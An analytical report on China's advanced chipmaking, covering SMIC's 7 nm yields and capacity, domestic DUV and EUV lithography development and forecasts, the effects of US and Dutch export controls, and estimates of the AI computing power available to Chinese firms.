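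The most specific yield figure concerns Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips. In an article on the company's 2026 production target, Tom's Hardware reported that four out of five of its chips from SMIC missed their targets. That 20 per cent yield is poor, given that TSMC's far more advanced 2 nm process had exceeded 60 per cent in test runs. Some of the rejects were probably only too slow, though, and could be sold as lesser products. At the other extreme, SMIC was rumoured to have yields of 60 to 70 per cent at 5 nm. Wccftech reported that another leaker thought the rumour was made up, and that he had earlier estimated that using DUV made SMIC's 5 nm chips cost about 50 per cent more. Neither the rumour nor his estimate deserves much weight.

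Yield also depends on the size of the chip, since a larger one is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose 70 per cent of chips the size of the Kirin 9030 (140 mm²) work, and defects fall at random. The yield for a chip of area $A$ is then $0.7^{A/140}$:

- At 400 mm², about 36 per cent of the chips work.
- At 665 mm², about 18 per cent work.

These are the areas of the processor dies, the individual pieces of silicon, in two generations of Huawei's AI chips. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, Huawei replaced two dies of about 665 mm² with two of about 400 mm², probably to improve yields as it came to depend more on SMIC. With the illustrative numbers, this change would double the working silicon from each wafer.

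TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) argued that low yields would make N+3 unviable for large AI chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei is using N+3 for its Ascend 950 anyway, and that one version was in mass production in early 2026. TechInsights could still be right about the economics, but Huawei doesn't seem to need the chips to make commercial sense.

Estimates of capacity are more consistent. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, put China's 7 nm and 5 nm output at under 20,000 wafers in February 2026, presumably per month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says that a second foundry, Hua Hong, is also starting 7 nm production and expects to make several thousand wafers a month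 by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing its processes to Hua Hong on the government's orders.

Advanced chipmaking capacity is clearly short for now. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in late September 2026 that it "remains very limited" and that phone and AI chips compete for it, according to The Indian Express' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*. Huawei usually has more reason to play down its difficulties under sanctions than to exaggerate them, as companies sometimes do.

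### The machines SMIC already had

SMIC's 7 nm production depends almost entirely on imported lithography machines. The Dutch began to require licences for the better immersion DUV machines only in September 2023, two years after SMIC's first 7 nm chips. Chinese firms used the time to buy machines. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, customers in China accounted for 29 per cent of ASML's sales in 2023. Many of those machines went to factories that make older types of chips, but some of the same models can do 7 nm work.

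An earlier ban on immersion machines would have left SMIC with dry DUV machines, which have an aperture of about 0.93. The half-pitch formula gives these a half-pitch of about 58 nm, or a pitch of 116 nm. Double patterning reduces the pitch only to 58 nm, so SMIC would have needed quadruple patterning for every layer with a pitch near 40 nm. No foundry has made 7 nm chips commercially that way. If the Dutch and American governments aimed to prevent 7 nm production, they needed to withhold immersion machines instead of EUV machines, or at least as well as them.

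China has probably bought enough immersion machines that their number isn't the main limit today, and the stock seems large enough for some growth. If an immersion machine performs 100,000 wafer passes a month and each 7 nm wafer needs 50, one machine supports 2,000 wafers a month. China would then need about 10 machines for its present output and 50 for the goal of 100,000 wafers a month. Real machines may do better or worse, and other factories need them too. Replacing the machines would be slow, since James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML.

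Restricting servicing could matter more than restricting new sales. An immersion machine can run for decades, but it needs new laser parts and regular recalibration. The October 2022 rules restricted ASML's American staff from doing this work, but its other staff could continue. If the Dutch government ended that service too, the 7 nm lines would probably suffer first, because multi-patterning tolerates so little misalignment. There doesn't seem to be a public estimate of how long they would last. Chinese engineers have long experience with these machines and could keep some running with parts taken from others.

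### Did the controls fail, or is DUV a dead end?

Many people took SMIC's 7 nm chips as proof that the controls had failed. Geoffrey Williams, an economist whom Kwang and Lee also interviewed, thinks the time when Western governments could stop China by restricting intellectual property or people is "long gone". But Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that people in the industry had fully expected the first chip. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* pointed out that such chips take years to develop and that SMIC had been working on them for a long time.

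The dates support Clarke and TechInsights. SMIC shipped its first 7 nm chips more than a year before the broad rules of October 2022, so those chips aren't evidence that the rules failed. Withholding EUV machines also couldn't have been expected to prevent a process that TSMC had managed without them. The later chips are better evidence against the controls, because since the 2022 rules SMIC has moved from N+2 to N+3 and begun to share both processes with another company.

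Those who call DUV a dead end have the physics on their side, though the end is further off than they sometimes suggest. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible next process, N+4, with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, on a par with TSMC's N5. It would need wiring pitches of about 35 and 36 nm in two layers where SMIC now uses double patterning. For double patterning to reach 36 nm, $k_1$ would have to be

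$$\frac{36 \times 1.35}{193} \approx 0.252$$

which is almost exactly the optical floor of 0.25, and 35 nm falls below it. Both layers would therefore probably need quadruple patterning, with all the extra steps that involves. A further process, N+5, might reach 164 million by moving power to the back of the chip, but Ahmad and Wagner expect it to be much more expensive than getting the same density with EUV.

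TSMC is also improving its chips. Its N3P process fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, twice as many as SMIC's N+3, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two until 2030.

Huawei gets around the limit by stacking dies, but this uses more of the advanced silicon that China is short of. The two dies of the Kirin 9050 Pro measure about 121 mm² each, or 241 mm² in total, according to the Taiwanese report. The Kirin 9030 needed about 140 mm². Each phone therefore takes roughly 70 per cent more silicon, not counting any chips that SMIC or its partners ruin while joining the layers.

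By a rough estimate, the lack of EUV has delayed SMIC by two to four years. SMIC started making 14 nm chips about four years after TSMC's comparable process, and its lag at 7 nm was about five years. EUV was not essential for either, so these lags are a rough guide to how SMIC would have done without the ban. TSMC introduced N5 in 2020, so SMIC would have matched it in 2024 or 2025 if it had stayed four or five years behind. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will probably use N+4 in an AI chip due in late 2028, and a phone chip might come a year earlier. That implies a lag of seven or eight years.

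This estimate could easily be too high. Intel, which could buy EUV machines freely, began volume production with them in 2023, four years after TSMC. SMIC had less experience and might have taken even longer. Without the controls, Huawei would also have stayed with TSMC, and SMIC would have lacked its most important customer for advanced chips. On the other hand, the date for N+4 is still a forecast, and every month it slips adds a month to the delay.

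## How long will it take China to build its own lithography machines?

SMIC prints its 7 nm chips on ASML machines, and it can't expand far beyond what those machines allow until Chinese firms build replacements. Chinese firms started making immersion DUV machines in small numbers in 2026. They also have a prototype EUV machine, but it hasn't made a working chip yet. Chinese machines good enough for 7 nm production will probably arrive in the early 2030s, and commercial EUV machines in the middle or late 2030s. Published forecasts vary more widely, largely because they are for different milestones.

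### Why an EUV machine is hard to copy

Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024). To make the light, lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, as described in Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Very little of that light reaches the wafer, because even a good EUV mirror absorbs roughly 30 per cent of it. If the light meets ten mirrors on the way, the share that arrives is

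$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

The source therefore has to be very powerful, or the machine will be too slow to be worth running. If a 250-watt source exposes a wafer in 20 seconds, a 10-watt source would need more than eight minutes. ASML's demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and those in its next model still delivered no more than 11 watts in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML didn't introduce 250-watt sources until 2018 and 2019 (dates from The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*).

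The mirrors in an EUV machine take months to make, and ASML gets them from Carl Zeiss of Germany. The stage that carries the wafer must move it quickly under the beam while placing each pattern within a nanometre or two of the layer below. Immersion machines also need precise stages, so Chinese engineers can at least practise on those.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and The Substrate, reports that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. ASML has tied the most important suppliers to itself. It owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its EUV optics, which works only for ASML, and in 2013 it bought Cymer, which makes its light sources. A Chinese toolmaker would struggle to buy these parts even without export controls, so the controls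 don't explain all of China's lag in toolmaking.

### ASML's eighteen years

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but chipmakers didn't sell chips made with EUV until 2019. In between, ASML shipped demonstration tools to researchers from 2006 to 2008, a fuller prototype in 2010 and the first machine meant for high-volume production in 2017. TSMC started using EUV for 5 nm chips in 2020. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* dates the start of the basic research to 1981.

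Money alone was not enough to commercialise extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML spent more than €6 billion on it over 17 years, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company to keep the work going. Canon and Nikon tried to commercialise EUV too but failed, even though they were already experienced makers of lithography machines.

These dates show how much work remains once a prototype produces light. A first working chip proves that the parts work together, at least briefly. Volume production requires a machine that exposes many wafers an hour for months, with few enough defects that the chipmaker makes a profit or keeps its losses to a level its government will accept.

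### The Shenzhen prototype

Two people with knowledge of China's secret EUV project told Reuters in December 2025 that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. It took up nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The team had made it bigger to get more power after failing to match ASML's size.

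Former ASML engineers did much of the work. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019 with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and one recruit received an identity card in a false name. The team took components from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used export-restricted parts from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled lithography components while cameras filmed their desks. The main weakness was the optics, because the team couldn't get mirrors like Zeiss's.

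The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Neither date is for mass production, but The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) mistakenly described 2028 as the mass-production target.

Salvaged parts let China's engineers learn to assemble an EUV machine before Chinese suppliers can make every component. That may save years, since China can work on assembly and components at the same time. But there aren't enough second-hand parts to equip many factories, so we can infer little from the prototype about when China could make EUV machines in quantity.

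Little firm news of the machine emerged over the following year. In autumn 2026 Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). In October a start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV source without switching it on. It claimed an output above 15 watts, more than 100 hours of continuous running and 90 per cent domestic components. Tom's Hardware says Langdao probably measured the light at the plasma, before some is lost on the way into the machine, whereas ASML measures it afterwards. The company is reportedly three to five years from a commercial product, which would be only a light source and not a complete lithography machine.

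Some earlier claims have failed. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but Tom's Hardware found no primary source that confirmed it.

### Immersion machines from Shanghai

China's progress with the older immersion technology is more solid. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported that a state-backed company had begun manufacturing the machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. "Mass production" overstates an output of five machines, since ASML makes about 130 a year.

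Reuters then named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, carried by The Straits Times). Aishengna has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which the state has backed since 2002, and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a toolmaker with links to Huawei. Yuliangsheng began testing an immersion prototype in 2025. Reuters' source said the new machine needed further testing and was still far from matching ASML's.

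It's unclear whether the first machines have reached customers. Reuters reported that the company expected to deliver them during 2026, but DIGITIMES reported in *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) that the first five were already at customers' factories by the end of July. Either way, the customers were still finding out whether the machines worked well enough.

SMEE's history suggests that this stage can be slow. It built a prototype of a 90 nm machine in 2011 but had made no commercial sales of it by 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Its sales have come mostly from simpler machines for chip packaging. The new machines it exhibited in November 2026 were dry ones that use longer wavelengths than immersion DUV, according to *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026). SMEE says its equipment has processed more than 10 million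 wafers, so customers evidently use some of its machines.

If Aishengna keeps to its plan, China will have about 25 domestic immersion machines by the end of 2027. If each could support 2,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, as an ASML machine might, together they would support 50,000 a month, or half of China's goal. But Aishengna's first machines are aimed at 28 nm chips and would need much better alignment to print 7 nm chips.

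Chinese lithography machines could increase 7 nm output before they can print the finest layers, because many layers of a 7 nm chip need only one exposure. If a wafer needs 50 immersion passes and Chinese machines do the 10 easiest, ASML's machines would have only 40 left and could handle 25 per cent more wafers. The gain would be smaller in practice because patterns from different makers' machines are harder to line up, but it could come several years before China has a machine that can print every layer.

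### Forecasts with different finishing lines

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. That estimate is too vague to check, and Fouquet had an interest in reassuring investors because ASML would lose sales to a Chinese rival.

Crowds of amateur forecasters have been more optimistic about China. In November 2024 participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 45 per cent chance that a Chinese organisation would produce an EUV machine capable of 90 wafers an hour before 2030. Nobody scored their answers, so they had little reason to think hard. *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023) is a looser question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecast stood at 80 per cent in September 2025, with only 38 forecasters. The two numbers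 are compatible, because a firm can market a machine that few customers want.

The investment bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines within two to five years but thinks it is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS relies partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers, which are better evidence of effort than of a working machine. It thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004.

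| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND crowd | November 2024 | EUV machine doing 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 | Average of individual judgements |
| ASML's chief executive | April 2025 | EUV technology | "Many, many years" | None given |
| Metaculus users | September 2025 | A Chinese firm markets an EUV machine | 80% before 2033 | Average of individual judgements |
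| People close to the Shenzhen project (Reuters) | December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | 2030, against an official target of 2028 | Inside knowledge |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis (AI Futures Project) | March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV ones | By 2030 | Not stated |
| Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University (The Star) | April 2026 | High-volume EUV production | Unlikely within a decade | A single demonstration is much easier |
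| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use of 7 nm-capable DUV | 2032–2038 | ASML's history |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use of 5 nm-capable EUV | 2037–2044 | ASML's history |
| UBS (TrendForce) | September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–2031 | Patents and comparison with ASML |
| UBS (TrendForce) | September 2026 | EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 | Patents and comparison with ASML |

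Most of these forecasts could be right at once. The Shenzhen team could get a working chip in 2030, a Chinese firm could advertise an EUV machine in 2032, and chipmakers could begin using such machines on a large scale in 2038. Only the RAND crowd's 45 per cent is hard to reconcile with the later dates.

The AI Futures Project's forecast was for machines that could print 7 nm chips and were already in large-scale commercial use. It took into account that Yuliangsheng was aiming to mass-produce a 28 nm machine in 2027, and Aishengna's first deliveries in 2026 put China perhaps a year ahead of that schedule. When Aishengna's machines became public, a month after the forecast, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, presented the deliveries as an embarrassment for it. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, errs in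 the other direction, with a headline that has a viable 7 nm machine "by 2038", the latest date in the AI Futures Project's range.

### How far to trust ASML's timetable

One of the AI Futures Project's two forecasting methods was to measure how long the world's industry took to develop a technology and add that to the year China started. For immersion DUV, the industry took 30 years, from the first research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. SMEE began in 2002, which gives 2032. Counting from the first commercial machines of a simpler DUV type (1991 for ASML and 2011 for SMEE) gives 27 years and a date of 2038.

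The second way was to match China's best machine to one of ASML's and assume that China would then progress at ASML's speed. The group took Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be roughly equal to an ASML machine from 2007. ASML had a 7 nm-capable machine eight years later, and TSMC was using such machines commercially after eleven, so China would reach those two stages in about 2033 and 2036.

For EUV, one can write the second method as

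$$\text{date} = 2025 + \frac{G}{s}$$

where $G$ is the number of years ASML took to get from a machine like the Shenzhen prototype to 5 nm production, and $s$ is China's speed relative to ASML's. The AI Futures Project treats the prototype as equal to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008, so $G$ is 12 to 14 years. At ASML's speed, China finishes between 2037 and 2039. If it goes one and a half times as fast, it finishes in 2033 or 2034. But if the prototype is really closer to ASML's first one, of 2001, $G$ is 19 years, and China finishes in 2044 at ASML's speed or about 2038 at the faster one.

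There are good reasons to expect China to go faster than ASML did. China can skip the time ASML spent on xenon before it settled on tin for its light source. It can also recruit people who have done the work before, steal designs, and use increasingly capable AI for software and simulation. The state's latest semiconductor fund has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its stated targets. ASML's suppliers needed a business case, but China's government may not much care about the cost. Groves failed to allow for the same possibility when he judged the Soviet Union's uranium ore.

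China's suppliers are not world leaders, as Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf were before they worked on EUV. Chinese firms have less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive coatings that DUV machines need, and have barely started on coatings for EUV. SMIC is also a less experienced partner than TSMC was for ASML, so it may find it harder to tell whether a bad wafer was caused by the lithography machine or by another step. Early in 2026, Chinese industry leaders described their own semiconductor sector as "small, fragmented and weak", according to TrendForce, though they were asking for more government support at the time.

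A forecast based on ASML's timeline also leaves out the possibility that China's effort fails, because ASML is the only firm that succeeded with EUV. Canon and Nikon never completed a commercial EUV machine. An average of how long successful bomb projects took has the same flaw, since it leaves out Iraq's and Libya's. The possibility of failure matters less than it would have in 2001, because ASML has since shown that commercial EUV is possible.

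The DUV forecast is probably a little too late. ASML's dates partly reflect when TSMC wanted to make 7 nm chips, and TSMC had to work through several earlier generations first. SMIC already knows how to make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning, so it could use a Chinese machine as soon as a good enough one existed. For the five-year plan to 2030, the industry leaders proposed trial operation of an entirely domestic 7 nm line, which fits large-scale use in the early 2030s.

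For EUV, the most likely date seems to be around 2035 to 2039. SMIC could perhaps have begun volume production with imported EUV machines in 2024 or 2025 if suppliers had been free to sell them. The ban would then delay China's volume use of EUV by 10 to 15 years, if the Dutch keep it in place. That is much longer than the two to four years estimated for matching TSMC's 5 nm density, which SMIC can do with DUV. The longer delay matters more for later generations of chips.

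### Did denial speed up Chinese toolmaking?

China planned to build its own lithography machines well before the United States tried to cut off its supply. A government roadmap from September 2015 called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. It also called for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020. SMEE never came close to that share, and the first immersion machines for customers came at least a year late. These were political targets, so missing them doesn't show that controls slowed the work, but the dates also don't support the idea that controls put China ahead of its own plans.

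Research spending followed a similar pattern. CSIS found that research budgets at eight listed Chinese equipment makers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. The sample excludes SMEE and Huawei's equipment businesses, which matter most for lithography but don't publish such figures.

The best evidence that export controls spurred China's efforts comes from Huawei. After American rules cut it off from TSMC in September 2020, Huawei began building up domestic toolmakers. SiCarrier, which came out of Huawei, started in 2021. Its subsidiary Yuliangsheng followed in 2022 and had a prototype immersion machine in testing by 2025. SMEE had been working on lithography since 2002 without selling an immersion machine. Yuliangsheng could draw on SMEE's experience and pay engineers more, but Huawei would have had little reason to get involved without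 the cut-off. China's EUV project also dates from about 2019, when the Dutch government withheld the export licence for SMIC's EUV machine.

Export controls also made Chinese chipmakers more willing to buy domestic tools. The AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine. That reluctance held back the toolmakers, who need their machines used in real factories to find the faults. The controls now give SMIC a reason to put up with those faults. According to TrendForce, the memory maker YMTC used to buy about half of its equipment from American firms and is moving to factories with mostly Chinese tools.

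Firms that can still buy from ASML often do. In November 2026 a Chinese sensor maker, Hanwang Microelectronics, installed its second ASML machine, and ASML was helping with the project, according to *Китай готовит новую фабрику микросхем* (2026). This suggests that chipmakers choose domestic lithography only when they are denied foreign machines or strongly fear they will be.

The fear of export controls can be enough to make a Chinese company try to replace American technology. YMTC assigned more than 800 people to remove it from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to the company. CSIS plausibly argues that the controls of 2018 to 2020 gave China a stronger motive to build its own tools but still let its toolmakers buy foreign components and advice, and that the October 2022 rules cut off much of that help. If this is right, the early controls did more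 to speed up Chinese toolmaking, and the later ones did more to slow it.

Denial has probably brought China's immersion machines forward by several years, given how little SMEE had achieved alone. The effect on EUV may be larger, since China would have had little commercial reason to copy ASML's machines if it could have bought them. The faster domestic programme shortens the net delay but doesn't cancel it, because without denial China would have had ASML's machines in the meantime. Denial could leave China ahead of where it would otherwise have been only if Chinese machines eventually became better or cheaper than ASML's, or protected China from a later, stricter embargo.

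### Cutting off DUV machines and servicing

Existing rules still let Chinese firms buy many immersion machines. The United States and the Netherlands block the most advanced models and restrict which factories can receive others, but Chinese buyers can get the NXT:1980Di, an ASML model that can print 7 nm chips with multi-patterning. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party complained that the restrictions on advanced DUV equipment apply only to particular companies. It also found that substitute firms kept receiving American tools until the government restricted those firms too.

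The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress since April 2026, would close much of this gap. It would ban sales of immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, as well as servicing of the machines they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to Tom's Hardware. As of mid-October 2026, the bill had not become law.

ASML's finance chief argued that month that the act would push China to build its own tools, The Vanguard USA reported. ASML stands to lose sales and service income, but the Hanwang case suggests he has a point about firms that can still choose their suppliers. The argument is weaker for SMIC and Huawei, which already have strong reasons to want Chinese machines. A ban would mainly reduce the number of wafers they can process while they wait for those machines.

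The effect of a servicing ban depends on when it starts. If the act became law on 1 January 2027 and the allies used their full 150 days, China would have about 13 domestic immersion machines by the end of that period under Aishengna's plan, most of them barely tested. A ban then could seriously damage 7 nm production. By the early 2030s, China might have more than 100 domestic machines and engineers who had spent years repairing them, and the same ban would do much less damage.

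## How much computing power do the controls keep from China?

China's lack of good chipmaking tools limits how many AI chips it can make, but Chinese firms have also bought, smuggled and rented foreign ones. Around the start of 2026, they had access to computing power from all these sources equivalent to roughly 2.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of what they would have had without controls. The shortfall then grew, because world output of AI chips more than doubled in 2026 and China could get little of it.

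### Output and stock

Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022 (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). By the specifications in the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the H200 counts as one H100, since it has the same processor with better memory, and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as $296/1979 \approx 0.15$. The unit ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20 for inference (running finished models), which depends more on memory speed. It overvalues Huawei's chips because their software often malfunctions.

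Some estimates count the chips made in one year, and others count all the chips in use. Suppose American firms start a year with 100 units of compute and Chinese firms start with 10. During the year, the American firms add 150 units and the Chinese firms add 7. The American advantage in new compute is about 21-fold, but the advantage in total compute rises only from 10-fold to about 15-fold (250 to 17).

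### What Huawei can make

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated in September 2025 that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips that year. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, according to Bloomberg's sources, as cited in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives a figure of 750,000 for Huawei's newest chips, apparently for 2026. Smaller Chinese firms add to this supply. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to 100,000 in 2026, according to a source in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

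American output is much larger, and not all of it is Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, at 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter.

| Chips | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, all Ascends | 2025 | 805,000 | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 |
| Huawei, 910C | 2026 (plan) | About 600,000 | Bloomberg, 2025 |
| Huawei, newest chips | 2026 | 750,000 | Perry World House |
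| Nvidia, Blackwell generation | Installed by end of 2025 | 3.1 million (about 7 million H100-equivalents) | Institute for Progress, December 2025 |
| Google TPUs from Broadcom | Third quarter of 2026 | About 800,000 (2 million H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI, November 2026 |

The H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than the 910C, so a 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100. Even if every Ascend made in 2025 had been a 910C, Huawei's output would have been about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 9 per cent of the Blackwell total.

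Huawei's 950PR, which went on sale in 2026, performs between Nvidia's H100 and H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That can't be true of raw processing power, because the H100 and H200 have the same amount and the 950PR has less. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours tight controls, puts it behind the H100. He says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei has since moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

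### Wafers or memory?

Wafers are probably not what holds Huawei's output down most. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Take Nikkei's lower figure for all of China, about 20,000, and suppose that half go to Ascends. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm². If only a fifth of them work, as reported for Cambricon's chips, SMIC would make

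$$10{,}000 \times 12 \times 140 \times 0.2 \approx 3.4 \text{ million}$$

good dies a year. That is enough for 1.7 million two-die chips, more than twice the 750,000 that Huawei is said to be making.

High-bandwidth memory is scarcer. Huawei had been using memory that Samsung shipped before the December 2024 ban, and SemiAnalysis expected output of Huawei's Ascend chips to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 unless smugglers or the Chinese memory maker CXMT made up the shortfall. If the newer production figures are right, the shortfall was made up. Sources told Reuters in September 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying memory on the grey market, typically at several times the price outside China. Huawei had raised the price of its best chip, the 950DT, by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan.

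A failure of enforcement also contributed a lot to Huawei's output. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Huawei got about 3 million dies from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, equivalent to roughly a million H100s. That equivalence is plausible, since 3 million dies would make 1.5 million two-die 910Cs, or about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Ascend production in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories could make alone.

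### The H20 and H200, in order

Nvidia's chips for China made up around 15 per cent of its sales while they were legal. According to Epoch AI, they were legal from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from about February 2024 to April 2025. The main chip in the second period was the H20. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia made about 1.46 million H20s, equivalent to roughly 220,000 H100s.

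In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and it later said it would grant them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip (AI Frontiers, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). The administration approved only limited quantities, and Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20 to promote domestic chips. In November 2025 the administration decided not to allow exports of a version of the newer Blackwell chip, and in December Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200.

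The formal rule followed in January 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and limited shipments to half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The chips also had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25 per cent tariff. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the think tank IAPS, calculates that the limit would allow 890,000 chips and raise China's processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. That baseline must mean compute acquired during the year, because China's existing stock was far too large for 890,000 chips to increase it by that much.

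Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described scrutiny from both Washington and Beijing. American officials probably weren't the main obstacle, because Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

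China's government wanted some of the chips but did not want to depend on them. In July, officials told firms that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* finds that participants in the Chinese debate commonly worry that Washington could cut off supplies again at will. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but they had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

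About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November, two people told Reuters (published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure may be too high. Very few chips had been shipped by mid-July, and Nvidia's sales to China of Hopper chips, the H200's generation, came to $2.4 billion from late July to late October. That would buy about 209,000 chips at the H20's price of $11,500, but fewer H200s, which cost more. However, the stockpile may include chips that Nvidia hadn't yet booked as sales.

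On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Going into December 2026, Washington still allowed H200 sales in principle, but Nvidia wasn't making the chips and China was keeping out most of those made earlier.

Another legal route could be larger. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. If each were as fast as an H20, the order would add about 450,000 H100-equivalents.

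### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute.

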